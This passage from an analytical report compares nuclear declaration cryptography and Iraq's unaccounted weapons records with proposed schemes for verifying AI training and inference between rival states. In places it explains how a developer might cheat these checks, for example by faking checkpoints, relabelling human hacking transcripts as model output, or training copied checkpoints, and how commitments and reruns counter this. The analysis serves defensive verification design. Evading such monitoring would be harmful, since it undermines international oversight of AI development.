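A plain hash would hide very little in a declaration like this. Suppose each entry gives one of 151,200 squares, one of five types of facility, one of four statuses and a number of warheads from 0 to 200, which allows about 608 million possible entries. Whenever the state opens one entry, it must also reveal the hash of the neighbouring one. An opponent who hashes a million guesses per second, which is slow for a modern computer, would find the neighbouring entry's contents within about ten minutes.

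Plain hashes would also show which entries are identical. In Glaser's example, a state declares 16 warheads and later opens the four entries for Site C. All four give the same site, warhead type and time, so their plain hashes would match, and anyone could have seen that these entries were the same even before the state opened them.

Adding a random number to each entry solves both problems. Glaser's entries contain 32 random hexadecimal digits, which multiply the number of guesses by about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Each entry needs its own number, because if they all shared one, the state would reveal it by opening the first entry, and the opponent could start guessing the others.

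The number of commitments may be informative no matter how much randomness a state adds. The National Research Council describes a scheme in which each warhead has one record, so the number of records reveals the size of the arsenal. A state can hide this by adding many meaningless records, but timing is harder to disguise. If a state sends a commitment whenever it moves a warhead, a sudden burst of commitments suggests unusual activity, and an opponent can compare the times with satellite pictures.

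### A passport for each warhead

Without a freeze, a declaration soon goes out of date because armed forces move warheads, service them and replace their parts. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that tracks each warhead through these changes. Every warhead has a "passport", and each event adds a line with the time, location, status, components, operation and people responsible. The state hashes each field with a separate random value, combines the hashes in a small hash tree and sends the root to the other side. Each line also contains the root of the warhead's previous line, so altering an old line would break the chain.

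The other side can't see this link until the state opens the field that contains it. It receives commitments without knowing which ones concern the same warhead. At agreed intervals it may ask the state to open certain fields, and it often learns more than those fields contain. Suppose the United States opens a line showing maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas, along with its link to the previous line. Maintenance doesn't move a warhead, so Russia now knows that the previous line also gave Pantex as the location.

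The state sends a zero-knowledge proof with each line, a short calculation showing that the hidden data obey agreed rules without revealing the data. The rules compare the new line with the previous one. For instance, the time must be later, a journey must take a plausible number of hours, and two different people must take part when an American warhead changes hands. These proofs do not show that a state's total number of warheads is below a treaty limit, because each covers only two consecutive lines in one passport. A proof about the total would have to cover all the passports together. Such a proof may well be possible, but Perry and Zhukov don't provide one.

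For now, the first exchange of data would reveal how many warheads each side has declared. Brown (2023) counts this as an advantage in *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*, an account of an earlier version. This is hard to reconcile with Perry and Zhukov's later claim that the commitments hide even the number of warheads. The stream of updates may hide it, but the initial commitments to all warhead records seem to disclose it unless the state adds dummies.

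The United States and Russia don't trust each other's hash functions, so the system applies both the American SHA-256 and the Russian GOST R 34.11-94 and joins the results. To swap in a different entry later, a state would have to find one that produces the same hashes under both functions. Using two functions doesn't strengthen secrecy in the same way, because an opponent who could reverse either hash would learn the entry.

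The protocol also allows for honest failures. In one of the paper's examples, Russia sends a warhead by rail on a journey that should take 72 to 80 hours, and a blizzard delays it by a day. Russia can't prove that the trip followed the rules. Breaking the rule obliges Russia to explain but doesn't establish a violation. Russia marks the line as an exception and opens the explanation, and the United States either accepts the explanation or takes the matter to a joint commission.

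On a rented server, the prototype took about 37 minutes to prepare and generate each proof, and the recipient could check it in a fraction of a second. Perry and Zhukov calculate that the records of 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would fit into 22.3 gigabytes. Generating 10,000 proofs a day would take about 260 such servers running around the clock, which a nuclear power could afford. Most of the computation comes from the two national hash functions, and a hash function designed for such proofs would reduce it considerably.

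### No treaty uses them yet

Neither the escrow nor the passport system is known to have been part of a treaty. Philippe and colleagues present a design, whereas the passport system has run on a computer. On 13 December 2022 its developers demonstrated it with 50 invented passports to 25 people from the White House, other parts of the American government, national laboratories and outside organisations. Nobody had yet tried systematically to defeat it. The developers' only Russian contact was the Academy of Sciences, and they had not discussed cryptography with it.

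The attendees asked about warheads that a state leaves out of its declaration. William Moon, who led the technical team, conceded that the system would track only declared warheads. He thought a second inventory system for the rest would be difficult to run, because staff would have to keep the two from interfering with each other at the same bases and on the same trains. In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) add other checks to the passports, including sensors on the equipment that handles and transports warheads, and inspections of suspect sites. Their protocol is still a draft, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made negotiations on it unlikely for now.

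### Sealing a training run

A developer could seal a training transcript much as North Korea would seal its declaration. The transcript would list checkpoints, data and settings instead of sites, and the developer would publish only a root. To check an entry, the verifier would ask the developer to open a segment of the run and would then rerun it, which corresponds to visiting a site. The developer could also open the transcript in layers, starting with the settings and the amount of computing power, and opening the data only if the verifier had further questions.

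Random checks can't find a training run that the developer never declared, just as they can't find an undeclared nuclear site. Shavit's chip logs help with this in roughly the same way that Garwin's tags do for tanks. The inspector starts with something found on a chip and asks for the record that matches it.

Guessing would be a particular problem for training data, since much of it comes from public web pages and books. If a developer published a plain hash of every document, a competitor could hash its own copy of the web and reconstruct a large part of the list. Hashing each document together with a secret random number prevents this. It also prevents a publisher from checking for its books without the developer's help, but that check would be unreliable even with plain hashes, because a developer could hide a book by changing one character, which would change the hash.

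The dates of the commitments would show competitors when a run began and how long it lasted. To avoid this, a developer could post one root every day, whether or not it was training anything.

The parallel is weakest on timing. A warhead declared in March is normally still there for an inspector to count in June, but a model's weights at a given step survive only if the developer saves a copy before the next update, perhaps a few seconds later. A single declaration at the end of the run would therefore come too late to rule out an invented history.

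Philippe and colleagues briefly describe a version of the escrow that would suit training better. The state makes a new commitment in every period, and each one also covers the hash of the one before. A developer could do this daily and include a fresh random number from the verifier each time. If the verifier records when each commitment arrives, it knows on which day the developer made it. The developer could still commit to old weights, so the verifier would not know when the weights were produced. Moon expected states to report warhead movements 30 to 90 days afterwards, which protects current operations, but a 90-day delay in training declarations would give a developer plenty of time to fake a checkpoint.

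The passports are an even closer match for training records, because each entry has to follow from the previous one. Similarly, in training, the earlier weights and the next batch determine the later weights, apart from hardware noise. Zero-knowledge proofs of these updates are still far too slow for large models, so a verifier would have to rerun samples of the training. A passport also relies on a warhead being in only one place at a time, whereas a developer can copy a checkpoint and train the two copies separately. If the developer commits to the records of only one copy, the chain will look complete.

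Sealing also makes lost records more serious. To open a commitment, a party needs the exact file and the random number used to seal it. If North Korea lost the file for Site C, inspectors could still go there and count the warheads. A developer whose disk has failed has only a hash, which shows that it committed to something on a certain day. A dishonest developer that never had a checkpoint could have posted a random string instead, and without the file the verifier can't tell them apart.

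## Iraq's missing weapons records

Between 1991 and 2003, Iraq claimed to UN inspectors that it had destroyed both its banned weapons and the records of them, but it couldn't prove this. The inspectors listed large quantities as unaccounted for, and some governments concluded that Iraq still had them. After the invasion of March 2003, American-led search teams found no stockpiles. Iraq had failed to account for the weapons as required, but the missing records were poor evidence that it had kept any.

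### What Iraq had to declare

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War. It gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and its material for nuclear weapons. Iraq also had to let international inspectors supervise the destruction or removal of all these items. The IAEA handled the nuclear items, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Trade sanctions would continue until the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every step.

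Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare what it had, but it did not mention records of any kind, including production records like those inspectors used to check South Africa's uranium. In August 1991 the Council went further with Resolution 707, according to *U.N. Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991). The resolution demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of every aspect of the programmes and told Iraq to stop hiding, moving or destroying material and equipment, much of which Iraq had already destroyed.

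### The secret destruction of 1991

Much of what outsiders know about that summer comes from *Biological Warfare* (2004), a chapter of the final report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion. In the week after resolution 687, the heads of Iraq's weapons programmes met with their inventories and drew up options, from declaring everything to hiding everything. Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the weapons industry, chose a mixture. Iraq declared only part of its chemical weapons and missiles, and none of its biological and nuclear programmes. It hid 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents in a canal embankment and a disused railway tunnel.

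In late June, Iraqis fired warning shots over the heads of nuclear inspectors, who still came back with photographs of undeclared enrichment equipment. Iraq's leadership feared another war. An official telephoned Mahmud Bilal, a scientist from the chemical weapons programme, and ordered him to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Bilal replied that this was impossible, the official told him to use the air force and the missile troops.

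By destroying the weapons without inspectors present, Iraq violated resolution 687 and lost its best chance of proving what it had done. It had little other evidence:

- Kamal had ordered the destruction of the biological agents in May, together with all documents about their research, development and production, according to the scientist who led the work on bacteria.
- Nobody had recorded which agent went into which warhead. Iraq declared five warheads with anthrax, inspectors found traces in seven, and Iraq changed its account.
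- The explosions scattered fragments and left live munitions in the ground, so UNSCOM had to stop digging at the main bomb site in 1997.
- Workers treated liquid agents with chemicals and dumped them. Inspectors can count bomb casings, but they can't tell from traces of anthrax in the soil how many litres somebody poured there.

### The gap of 6,500 chemical bombs

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, began work there in November 2002 under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. On 27 January 2003, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had declared using up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988 in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document gave the number as 13,000 (Blix, 2003, *An Update on Inspection*).

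Each bomb Iraq had dropped on Iran was one fewer that it should have had left. If the document was right, Iraq had not dropped some 6,500 of the bombs it said it had, and these held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix told the Council that, without evidence to the contrary, it had to assume these quantities were "unaccounted for".

The document's history did not help Iraq's case. An UNSCOM inspector had found it in a safe at air force headquarters in 1998, and Iraqi officials had taken it from her. Iraq handed it over only after inspections resumed.

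UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document dated two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, gives Iraq's explanation for the gap. Iraq said that one of its officers had compiled the air force figures in 1995, after three air bases had lost their records during the fighting of 1991, so the figures left out every bomb from those bases. If this was true, the unaccounted-for bombs had been dropped on Iran years earlier. The three bases would have had to supply a third of all the chemical bombs used in the war with Iran, which inspectors could perhaps have checked by questioning pilots and ground crews. UNMOVIC was still reviewing the explanation and wanted to know who the officer was and where to find him.

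The numbers matched much better where inspectors could count the munitions themselves. A table from the Parliament of Australia compares Iraq's declarations with UNSCOM's counts of munitions left after the Gulf War. Iraq declared 1,243 mustard-gas bombs of the smaller type, and UNSCOM counted 1,233. Iraq declared 1,426 of the larger type, and UNSCOM counted 1,418.

### The presumption about anthrax

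Iraq declared that it had produced 8,445 litres of anthrax, nearly all of it in 1990 at a plant called Al Hakam. UNSCOM calculated how much it could have produced:

| Basis of the figure | Litres of anthrax |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration | 8,445 |
| Growth medium (nutrients for bacteria) that Iraq couldn't account for | 15,000 to 25,000 |
| Capacity of the available equipment | 22,000 to 39,000 |

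The two larger figures are estimates of what was possible. A bakery could also have produced far more bread than it did. UNMOVIC looked for evidence of what Iraq had actually made, and its argument went as follows:

1. UNMOVIC had information, which it did not publish, that Iraq held 7,000 litres more biological agent at the start of the war than it had declared. Most likely all of this was anthrax.
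2. Two plants together could have made about that much in the first two weeks of January 1991. This would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms as lost or stolen.
3. Iraq also had a reason to make more. It planned to fit aircraft with twelve spray tanks, which would have needed over 24,000 litres, but by its own account it had only about 3,400 litres left after filling its bombs and warheads.
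4. UNMOVIC estimated that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from Al Hakam during the war. (The 3,400 litres and the extra 7,000 come to 10,400.)
5. Iraq said it had destroyed all its bulk anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC found this improbable, because staff were then removing every trace of the weapons work before inspectors arrived and would hardly have brought anthrax back.

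From this UNMOVIC drew a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres, which might still exist.

The first four steps rest on some positive evidence. The conclusion goes further than the fifth step allows, because anthrax not destroyed at Al Hakam in July could have been destroyed elsewhere or at another time. UNMOVIC recognised this possibility in the same document, asking Iraq for proof if it had destroyed the anthrax later than declared.

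### How resolution 1441 joined the two failures

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity to comply". Resolution 1441, whose text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), required a new "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration within 30 days. The Council decided that Iraq was already in material breach, which in treaty law is a breach serious enough to let the other side suspend the agreement. Paragraph 4 defined a further material breach as false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" a failure to comply with the resolution and cooperate fully.

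Read literally, the paragraph requires both a false statement or omission and a failure to cooperate, so a state that left something out by mistake but otherwise cooperated fully would not be in further breach. But the UN's summary in the same press release says that any false statement or omission would be enough. The United States and Britain covered both parts in their 2003 draft resolution, which CBS News published. It noted that Iraq's declaration contained false statements and omissions and that Iraq had also failed to cooperate.

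Iraq's 12,000-page declaration of December 2002 included an old document that was missing a table of imported growth medium, and somebody had renumbered the pages. The table covered some 650 kilograms, which Blix estimated was enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Nobody had to find a weapon to see that the table had clearly been omitted, probably deliberately, but the omission didn't establish that anybody had used the medium to grow anthrax.

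Even an honest government can't give an accurate figure if it doesn't know how much anthrax it once made, and admitting this leaves its declaration incomplete.

The resolution also did not distinguish between a missing table and a hidden warhead when it set out the consequences of a breach. Inspectors would report any breach, and the Council would meet to consider it. The text also recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". France welcomed the resolution because it ruled out an automatic use of force. The United States said that nothing in it stopped a country from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions.

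### "Unaccounted for" and "still there"

Iraqi officials wanted the inspectors to presume their country innocent. Blix answered that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had forbidden weapons nor that it had none, adding that "presumptions do not solve the problem". On 7 March 2003, in a speech published by the Acronym Institute, he asked Iraq for credible accounts of the missing items, or for the items themselves, "if they exist". The inspectors did not always avoid presumptions, however, as his own staff had written of a "strong presumption" about anthrax the day before.

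Earlier reports had made the same distinction. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that Iraq no longer had most of its banned weapons programmes, though important questions remained open. The IAEA saw no sign of significant nuclear material but could not rule out that Iraq had hidden some.

Before the war, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held stocks of up to 500 tonnes. RFE/RL (2003) wrote that American officials seized on Blix's January report to support their case. The American assessment relied on more than missing records. A defector's reports of mobile biological laboratories, for instance, were central to it, but the Survey Group later found him unreliable.

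### What the Survey Group found

In October 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group's work, told a Senate committee that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, as Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports. The Survey Group was slightly more cautious about biological weapons, judging that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent. It found no mobile laboratories and no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996.

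UNMOVIC was right about much of the anthrax story. Staff had taken some of the anthrax from Al Hakam to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, near Baghdad, in April 1991, and later destroyed it there without declaring it. They kept up the false account until after the invasion. They said they were afraid to tell the regime that they had dumped anthrax, even deactivated anthrax, within sight of one of Saddam's palaces, and thought a new story would only complicate matters with the UN. The inspectors had correctly identified a lie, but at least part of what the staff were hiding was that they had destroyed anthrax.

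Another gap may have come from a mistaken record. Iraq had made 200 casings for a biological bomb and gave UNSCOM an account of all of them. Bilal later gave a different one:

| Casings | Iraq's account in the 1990s | Bilal's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Filled bombs destroyed at a firing range | 157 | 133 or 134 |
| Empty casings destroyed elsewhere under UN supervision | 37 | 60 or 61 |
| Defective casings thrown into a river | 6 | 6 |

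Both versions add up to about 200. Bilal said the figure of 157 came from an officer's diary and was wrong. UNSCOM's data partly support him, since they show 58 casings destroyed under supervision. If he was right, inspectors had spent years looking for some 23 filled bombs that never existed. The Survey Group did not draw that conclusion, and warned that fragments of up to 25 bombs might still be in the ground.

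The Survey Group had access to Saddam and many of his senior officials but still could not work out how much of each agent Iraq had made, loaded into weapons or destroyed. Iraq could probably not have settled these questions in 2003 even if it had been completely honest. The Survey Group nevertheless judged that Iraq had violated its obligations up to the war by giving false production figures and a false account of the disposal.

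### How much a missing record proves

The value of a missing record as evidence depends on how often records go missing for innocent reasons. Let $S$ mean that a state has a hidden stock and $M$ that its records are missing. Then

$\frac{\Pr(S \mid M)}{\Pr(\text{no } S \mid M)} = \frac{\Pr(M \mid S)}{\Pr(M \mid \text{no } S)} \times \frac{\Pr(S)}{\Pr(\text{no } S)}$

Suppose an inspector initially sees a 50 percent chance that a state has a hidden stock of weapons, and a 95 percent chance that a state hiding one would lack records. Missing records then raise the probability of a hidden stock to 95 percent if only 5 percent of innocent states would lack them, but to just 51 percent if 90 percent would. These numbers are invented, but Iraq was much closer to the second case. Its leaders had ordered documents destroyed so they could deny that the programme had ever existed, and they would have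 had that motive whether or not they kept any weapons.

An internal letter from August 1995 was better evidence than the absence of a production log, because it bore directly on whether Iraq still had anything to hide. In it, the official in charge of relations with the inspectors listed the secrets that Kamal, who had just fled to Jordan, might give away. The list included several undeclared activities but no existing chemical or biological weapons. The Survey Group judged the letter authentic.

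For AI developers, the equation means that someone should find out how often honest companies lose training records before a treaty creates a presumption based on missing ones. The rate would differ between a large company with automatic backups and a university group that stores checkpoints on borrowed disks.

### The case for distrusting Iraq

The inspectors had reason to distrust Iraq, which made each admission about its biological weapons only when its previous story had become hard to maintain. It denied having a programme until July 1995, by which time UNSCOM had collected overwhelming evidence of one. It then admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. After Kamal defected the following month, Iraq admitted the weapons too and handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm.

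The concealment continued. In January 2003 inspectors found some 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, many about enriching uranium with lasers. According to the Survey Group, Iraqi officials had reportedly collected sixteen boxes of papers showing discrepancies in the munitions figures shortly before UNMOVIC arrived, and given them to the intelligence service to hide or destroy. Iraq had also tested a missile to 183 kilometres.

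An inspector who accepted Iraq's word in these circumstances would have been negligent, and would have taught other states that they could end an investigation by destroying their records. Governments also don't have to wait for proof before they respond to a danger, and even a 10 percent chance that a state has 10,000 litres of anthrax is a good reason to keep inspecting.

A government needs much stronger evidence to start a war than to continue inspections. In the two months to late January 2003, UNMOVIC carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites, and Iraq gave it prompt access with one exception. The inspectors could have reduced the uncertainty further, though they could probably never have removed it.

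### Keeping the two findings apart

The Security Council could have required separate findings on whether Iraq had documented what it did with its weapons and whether positive evidence showed that some remained. Missing documentation could have justified continued sanctions and monitoring, and the Council could have reserved the most serious measures for cases with positive evidence of remaining weapons. UNMOVIC partly made this distinction. It sorted the open questions into 29 groups and noted that some were open for lack of convincing evidence, while in a few cases evidence contradicted Iraq's account. But it didn't have a separate category for evidence that weapons still existed.

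UNMOVIC also listed what Iraq could do to resolve each question, partly so that nobody could keep adding new demands. Many items were documents Iraq said it no longer had. A fair procedure would have to accept substitutes, and Blix suggested several, including budgets, shipping papers and interviews with former staff. In February and March 2003, Iraq also excavated the remains of another 104 biological bombs, which brought the number UNMOVIC accepted as accounted for to 128. According to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003), Iraq was also about to propose a way of measuring how much anthrax and nerve agent it had destroyed, though UNMOVIC doubted the method would settle the anthrax question.

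People also need a safe way to correct a false account. The scientists at Radwaniyah were afraid of their own government, and under resolution 1441 the truth would have exposed an earlier false statement. A fixed period for corrections without penalty might have made it safe to correct that statement, but it would hardly have removed the scientists' fear of their government. Private interviews were supposed to help with that fear, but by 27 January none of the eleven people UNMOVIC had approached would speak without an Iraqi official present.

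Some gaps in the records will remain under any procedure. UNMOVIC thought that stricter long-term monitoring could partly compensate for them, since inspectors who can't establish what happened to old anthrax can still watch the places where somebody might make more. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor a developer's chips more closely after it has lost its records.

The simplest safeguard is to have a witness when forbidden items are destroyed. A letter that became binding on Iraq through resolution 1441 barred it from destroying weapons material or records without inspectors present, but by then the weapons and most of the records had been gone for eleven years. A developer that secretly deleted a forbidden model would have trouble proving it, much as Iraq did with its anthrax. If an inspector hashed the weights and watched the deletion, the developer could at least prove what it had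 deleted and when, though not that it had kept no other copy.

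## Plans from 2024 to 2026 for checks between rival states

An American inspector who hashes a Chinese model's weights on a Chinese machine may get a false hash, but an American machine may copy the weights. Much recent research on AI treaties addresses this problem. Three long reports from 2024 and 2025 survey what rival states could check, and a more recent working paper describes one system in detail. Nobody has yet built such a system in full.

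### What states would declare, and to whom

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. For declared work, the verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs came about as the developer claims, and that they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, the verifier has to account for all the chips in known data centres, and make sure that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so if the chances of detection are 95, 95, 90 and 30 percent, the cheat will generally face only a 30 percent chance of being caught.

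The plan also describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. The plan covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

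*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains how a data centre's operator could account for the use of its chips. The operator would keep a registry of the work the chips did, and a verifier would rerun part of that declared work in another data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then argue that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

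In Shavit's example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the forbidden run needs 2.75 million of them. The operator therefore has to account for more than 96.2 percent of the chip-hours. This is more lenient about missing records than a presumption of violation would be. An operator that loses the logs for 500,000 chip-hours still has a good defence, because the run would not fit in that gap. But a cheat could spread the run over ten months and use only 0.4 percent of the chip-hours in each, so the verifier has to keep a running total of unaccounted chip-hours.

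*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states can't verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One of its schemes would put special verification hardware into data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The paper deliberately assumes difficult conditions, for instance that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that the rules may have to cover secret military uses.

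The strictest duty to keep records is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that works on risks from advanced AI. One of the draft's example rules would require developers to report AI systems during and after training. Developers would have to commit to all checkpoints, and to the training data used between them, with at least one independent body, which would receive only the commitments.

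In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a plan in which the United States and China would forbid any training run above a certain size unless the developer declares it in advance and allows monitoring.

| Plan | What has to be declared | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | models, data and code from large-scale work | before each periodic check | a government body or third party |
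| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | chip locations and a registry of chip activity | as the operator keeps the registry | the other state, using a trusted data centre |
| Harack and colleagues | depends on the agreement | for the parties to decide | the states themselves or a joint institution |
| Cankaya | all checkpoints and the training data between them | during and after training | at least one independent body |
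| Daley | every training run above a threshold | before the run | a jointly governed secretariat |

Requiring developers to declare training runs in advance would make some presumptions unnecessary. If inspectors found a large undeclared run, the developer would have broken the agreement whatever data it used, so the inspectors would only have to establish the run's size and date. But a declaration doesn't show that the developer then trained as it said it would. To check that, the verifier needs commitments made during the run.

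### One request through Cankaya's system

Cankaya assumes that each side is a government working with all its companies, and that neither will trust a chip made by the other. This seems fair, since researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

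The parts that both sides must trust therefore contain no computing logic. One is a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which copies a light signal and can be checked by an inspector with a microscope. Everything else runs on several machines at once, so each side can rely on its own.

Suppose a customer sends a request to an AI model in a Chinese data centre in May, and the United States is the verifier.

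1. Capture: The request reaches the servers through a network link with a tap on it. The tap hashes all the traffic in both directions, in groups of packets, without knowing where one request ends and the next begins.
2. Commitment: The tap sends signed hashes to both sides, and each side notes when they arrive. The data centre recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which request or file.
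3. Challenge: In August the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. It sends its choice through a one-way link to an isolated room in the data centre. The room holds at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party.
4. Re-execution: The data centre supplies the traffic behind the chosen hashes and the model that handled it. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reassembles the request and runs the model again. The fast AI chips that do this never receive the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip can't simply copy it.
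5. Disclosure: The clusters check whether the model was on an approved list and whether the agreement allowed this use. They release a verdict only if they all agree. If nothing is wrong, the verifier may get back no more than the hashes it asked about.

The American government never sees the request, the answer or the weights.

The rerun has to give exactly the same answer. This is possible if the data centre records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated such a rerun on a model with 4 billion parameters, though the program isn't yet optimised for speed.

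Training is harder to capture than a request because the chips constantly exchange gradients over very fast links that are expensive to tap. The data centre could instead treat the whole training cluster as one unit and tap only the links to the outside. The verifier would then have hashes of the data that went in and of any checkpoints that came out, but nothing from the steps in between, so it would have to rerun stretches of training from the committed checkpoints, as in the earlier schemes.

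To narrow this gap, the verifier could also request, at random moments, part of the data declared to be in a server's memory. A slow reply would suggest that the data was somewhere else. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's in this way.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The isolated room is expensive to guard, and a breach could expose the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would make the room unnecessary. It lets the prover show that it knows some secret $w$ for which

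$C(x, w) = y$

where both sides know the computation $C$, the input $x$ and the result $y$. For a training step, $x$ would contain the commitments to one checkpoint, the next checkpoint and the batch of data used between them. The secret $w$ would be the weights and data themselves. $C$ would check that these match the commitments and that the training step leads from the first checkpoint to the second. The verifier could check the proof on its own computer without handling any of the data.

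The published systems Cankaya describes prove that a model produced a certain output, which takes much less work than proving a training step:

- ZKML needed about an hour on 128 processor cores, and a terabyte of memory, for a model with 81 million parameters.
- zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip for a model with 13 billion parameters processing 2,048 tokens.

This is far too slow to check every request, but it may be fast enough to check random samples. One chip can make about 108 of the zkLLM proofs a day. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. If it set aside 100 chips for proofs, it could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If all the proofs succeed, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules.

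That share could still be almost 5 million requests a day. If requests take similar amounts of computation, these would occupy the equivalent of 56 chips, which is negligible for a rule on large training runs but could be serious for a rule against helping with cyberattacks. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, but this extrapolates well beyond the models tested.

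Proofs of training are much further from practical use than proofs of inference. The protocol mentioned by Srivastava and colleagues took 22 minutes to prove a single training step of a small network. zkLLM took less time to prove one pass through a model 1,300 times as large, although the hardware and the amount of data may have differed. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had about 18,000 steps. Proving that many at 22 minutes each would take nine months, even for the small network.

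Sampling would help here too. If a tenth of a run's steps were fabricated, 29 random checks would usually expose it, and they would take less than 11 hours. It is unclear how much longer the checks would take for a large model.

Rounding causes another difficulty, because these proofs calculate with whole numbers while AI chips use rounded fractions, so the results differ slightly. The difference barely affects the quality of the 13-billion-parameter model's text, but any difference changes a hash. To match the recorded output, a proof would have to reproduce the chip's rounding exactly, which Cankaya considers an open problem. Standard systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret. Researchers have found a way to hide it, but so far only for convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images.

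### Reinforcement learning and rolling commitments

In reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its own training data. For example, it might try to fix the same software bug 50 times. A grader, often another program, scores the attempts, and the next update makes the successful ones more likely. The updated model then produces the next attempts. A developer can't commit to this data before the run, because the data depends on weights that don't exist yet.

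The developer can instead make rolling commitments, committing to each portion of data soon after the model produces it. This could work like the version of the nuclear escrow in which a state makes a new commitment every period.

Before the run, the developer registers everything that already exists: the initial weights, the tasks, the grader's code, the training settings and the number of attempts per task. In each round $t$, the verifier sends a fresh random number $n_t$, which determines the choice of tasks and the random seeds for the attempts. The developer has the model make its attempts, scores them, and posts

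$c_t = H(c_{t-1} \circ H(W_t) \circ R_t \circ n_t)$

Here $W_t$ is the current weights and $R_t$ is the root of a hash tree over all the attempts and scores. Including the previous commitment $c_{t-1}$ links the rounds into a chain. To check a round, the verifier has a trusted cluster confirm that these weights produce these attempts, that the grader gives these scores, and that the update leads to the weights in the next commitment.

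A developer might secretly train on transcripts of break-ins written by human hackers and record them as the model's own attempts. The cluster can calculate how likely the model was to write each word, and will probably find the transcripts very unlikely. If it repeats the attempts from the same seeds, it will get different text.

A more careful developer could cheat by having the model make 1,000 attempts and recording only the 20 that teach the forbidden skill, all of which really came from the model. The verifier's random number prevents this because it fixes the seeds, and the developer has already registered how many attempts the model will make.

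Some attempts can't be repeated exactly. If the model looked something up on a website, the page may have changed since. The developer would have to store every page the model received, and hashes from a network tap could confirm that the pages arrived from outside at the stated time. If the developer generates attempts on separate chips that still hold slightly older weights, the record also has to state which version of the weights produced each attempt.

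The agreement also has to set the interval between commitments. A developer that posts once a day has most of a day to replace the data. If it has to post after every update, a ten-minute network failure will leave gaps in an honest developer's record. A reasonable rule might allow late commitments but require the verifier to rerun the whole stretch of training they cover. If the data is also missing, the chip-hours for that stretch could count as unaccounted for.

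### When a check fails

Any large system of checks will sometimes produce a mismatch at an honest data centre. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem, because a mismatch doesn't reveal its cause. The data centre may have run a forbidden workload, a stray particle may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the evaluation software may have produced an error. Cheats will blame malfunctions if that excuse is always accepted, but the agreement will soon collapse if every bug counts as a violation. Cankaya cites the misjudgment of Iraq's weapons as a warning.

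The draft treats three kinds of failure differently:

- If the data behind a hash is missing or doesn't match the hash, the data centre has failed the challenge outright.
- If the data matches but the rerun gives a different result, the parties have to investigate.
- If the clusters in the isolated room disagree with each other, they release no verdict, and the parties have to investigate that too.

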